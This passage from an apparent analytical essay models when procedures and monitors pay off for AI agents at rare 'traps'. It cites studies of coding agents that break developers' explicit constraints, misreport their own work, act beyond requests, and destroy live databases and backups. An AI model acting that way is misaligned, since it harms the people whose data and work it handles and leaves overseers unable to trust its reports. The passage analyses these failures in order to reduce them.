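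Interruptions can also help a weak agent with ordinary work. HASP raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require web search from 31.2% to 51.0%, while the model scored only 20.5% when given skills only as text in the prompt. Most of the programs that changed the agent's action sent it back to search when it tried to answer too soon. Other programs shortened its search queries and extracted the relevant parts of the results, so interruptions may not account for the whole gain. Interruptions plausibly help wherever the agent's next step is often wrong, which may be mainly at traps for a strong agent but includes much ordinary work for a weak one.

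### What the explanations miss

Each explanation has trouble with at least one earlier result.

| Explanation | Result that doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| Training has already taught the steps | Three capable models improved on office tasks when they had workflows containing only information they could have found themselves |
| The environment exposes ordinary errors | Planning nearly doubled the smallest Nemotron's success, although larger models had the same tests and error messages and gained nothing |
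| The procedure interrupts a wrong step | A list of permitted actions reduced overreach without making the agent stop at any point |

None of them explains why even the strongest models gained so much from SkillsBench's skills, which mostly supplied knowledge. Missing knowledge can also cause failures at traps, for example when an agent doesn't know that new libraries need approval.

The explanations make different predictions. If missing feedback is the main cause, a procedure's benefit at a trap should mostly disappear once the software returns an error there. If gaps in training are the main cause, the benefit should shrink after the model has trained on similar traps, even without new error messages.

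### The value of a procedure per task

A procedure can be worth using even if it barely changes the overall success rate, because a failure at a trap may do far more harm than an ordinary failure. Suppose a share q of tasks are traps. Without the procedure, the success rate is r₀ on routine tasks and t₀ at traps. With it, the rates are r₁ and t₁. A success is worth V, a failure at a trap causes an extra loss L, and the procedure costs c per task.

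Without the procedure, the average value of a task is

(1 − q)r₀V + q[t₀V − (1 − t₀)L].

With the procedure, r₁ and t₁ replace r₀ and t₀, and the developer also pays c. The difference is the net value of the procedure:

(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)V + q(t₁ − t₀)(V + L) − c.

For an invented example, suppose that 2% of tasks are traps and the procedure has no effect on routine tasks. It raises success at traps from 50% to 80%. A success is worth 1, a failure at a trap costs an extra 100, and the procedure costs 0.2 per task. The net value is

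0.02 × 0.30 × 101 − 0.2 ≈ 0.41 per task.

The overall success rate rises by only 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percentage points. If the agent succeeds on about 80% of all tasks, an experiment that recorded only overall success would need about 69,000 independent runs per condition to detect that gain reliably. The procedure would still be worth using if as few as 0.66% of tasks were traps.

If the extra loss from failing at a trap is only 5, the net value is 0.02 × 0.30 × 6 − 0.2, a loss of about 0.16 per task. Traps would have to make up about 11% of tasks for the procedure to break even. The procedure is wasteful here but very worthwhile in the other case, even though its effect on success is the same in both.

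The result also depends heavily on the procedure's cost. A cost of 0.2, a fifth of the value of a successful task, might be realistic if a person has to answer a question every time. A short automatic check might cost 0.01, and the procedure would then gain about 0.03 per task even with the smaller loss.

The formula assigns the same loss to every failure at a trap, but a few failures may account for most of the damage. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records and a Cursor agent that erased the live database of the company PocketOS and a backup. If 99 failures in a hundred each do 5 units of damage and one does 5,000, the average is about 55. A procedure that prevents only the smaller failures avoids 5 units each time, so using the average would greatly overstate its value.

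### How common are traps in real work?

No good estimate of q from real use exists. The closest evidence comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who studied 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Two reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine.

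| Kind of problem | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a developer's explicit constraint | 38.33% | 30 |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | 18 |
| Acting beyond the request | 10.20% | 8 |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. An episode can have more than one label, so the rows don't add up to a total. Malformed commands make up a small share, as one would expect if agents usually fix errors that their tools report.

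These rates can't be used directly as q. A session can contain several tasks, and many of the broken constraints, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list, weren't traps. The study misses problems that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment. It counts only failures, whereas q also includes traps that the agent handled correctly.

Counting failures is less of a problem than it seems. If f is the share of tasks that end in a failure at a trap, then f = q(1 − t₀). If the procedure prevents a share s of those failures, its benefit at traps is

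f × s × (V + L).

In the invented example, f is 1% and s is 60%, which gives the same benefit of about 0.61 before costs. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit without knowing q, by counting past failures at traps and testing what share of them the procedure would have prevented.

Tang and colleagues also provide some evidence about L. In their study, 90.50% of episodes took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust but caused no irreversible damage. This suggests that L is usually small when a developer is there to object. But the study's severity labels matched experts' labels only 64% of the time, and unattended runs could be much worse.

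Collections of incidents have the opposite weakness. They help show how large L can be, but they can't provide a rate because they don't count the tasks that agents completed safely. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), for example, lists 199 incidents, including 27 where an agent took a high-impact action without a suitable check, 27 where it went beyond its task, and 25 where it acted on the wrong target. Benchmarks provide rates, but these may differ from the rates in real work. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created files that nobody had requested in up to 10.33% of coding tasks.

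### Running the procedure only when there are signs of a trap

A developer can reduce the cost by running the procedure only when something suggests a trap. Let h be the share of traps that trigger it and a the share of routine tasks that trigger it by mistake. Ignoring the cost of the trigger itself, the net value is

(1 − q)a[(r₁ − r₀)V − c] + qh[(t₁ − t₀)(V + L) − c].

The table uses the same invented numbers, with false alarms on 5% of routine tasks.

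| When the procedure runs | Net value per task if L = 100 | Net value per task if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| On every task | 0.41 | −0.16 |
| When triggered, catching 80% of traps | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| When triggered, catching 31% of traps | 0.18 | 0.00 |

With the larger loss, the trigger has to catch about 69% of traps to do better than running the procedure on every task. Missing one trap loses as much value as skipping the procedure saves on about 150 routine tasks. With the smaller loss, a good trigger makes the procedure barely worthwhile.

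The 31% comes from a real trigger, a monitor that Kaynar and colleagues added to advise the agent during a run, but only after an error had appeared. Across all types of fault, the monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%, though some of that gain may have come from having a stronger model give the advice. The basic problem is that traps rarely produce the errors that trigger the monitor. When the fault was incomplete data, it acted in only 100 of 324 runs (31%), and false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The fault may have had no effect in some of the runs where the monitor didn't act, so its true hit rate is uncertain.

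Triggers based on what the agent is about to do seem more promising. Software can detect an attempt to delete data, install a package, send a message or report that the work is done, but it will also raise false alarms. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted temporary tables from live databases, as the developers had intended, though the deletions looked dangerous. Those developers had turned off approval prompts because routine confirmations interrupted their work. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive if the software can resolve it without asking anyone, for instance by checking whether a table is marked as temporary.

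The trigger should also be part of the software, because an agent that decides for itself when to load a skill may not load it when it matters. Even a well-timed reminder is not always enough. Ten of HASP's 26 programs for web search only added a fixed reminder, and including such reminders changed scores on three sets of questions by +3.5, −3.5 and −1.0 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks before using it widely. A test of that size could detect serious harm to routine work, but it would provide little evidence about traps. If 2% of tasks are traps, a sample of 50 contains one on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. To measure the effect at traps, developers would need tasks built for that purpose. They would also need records of real failures to estimate how often the effect matters.
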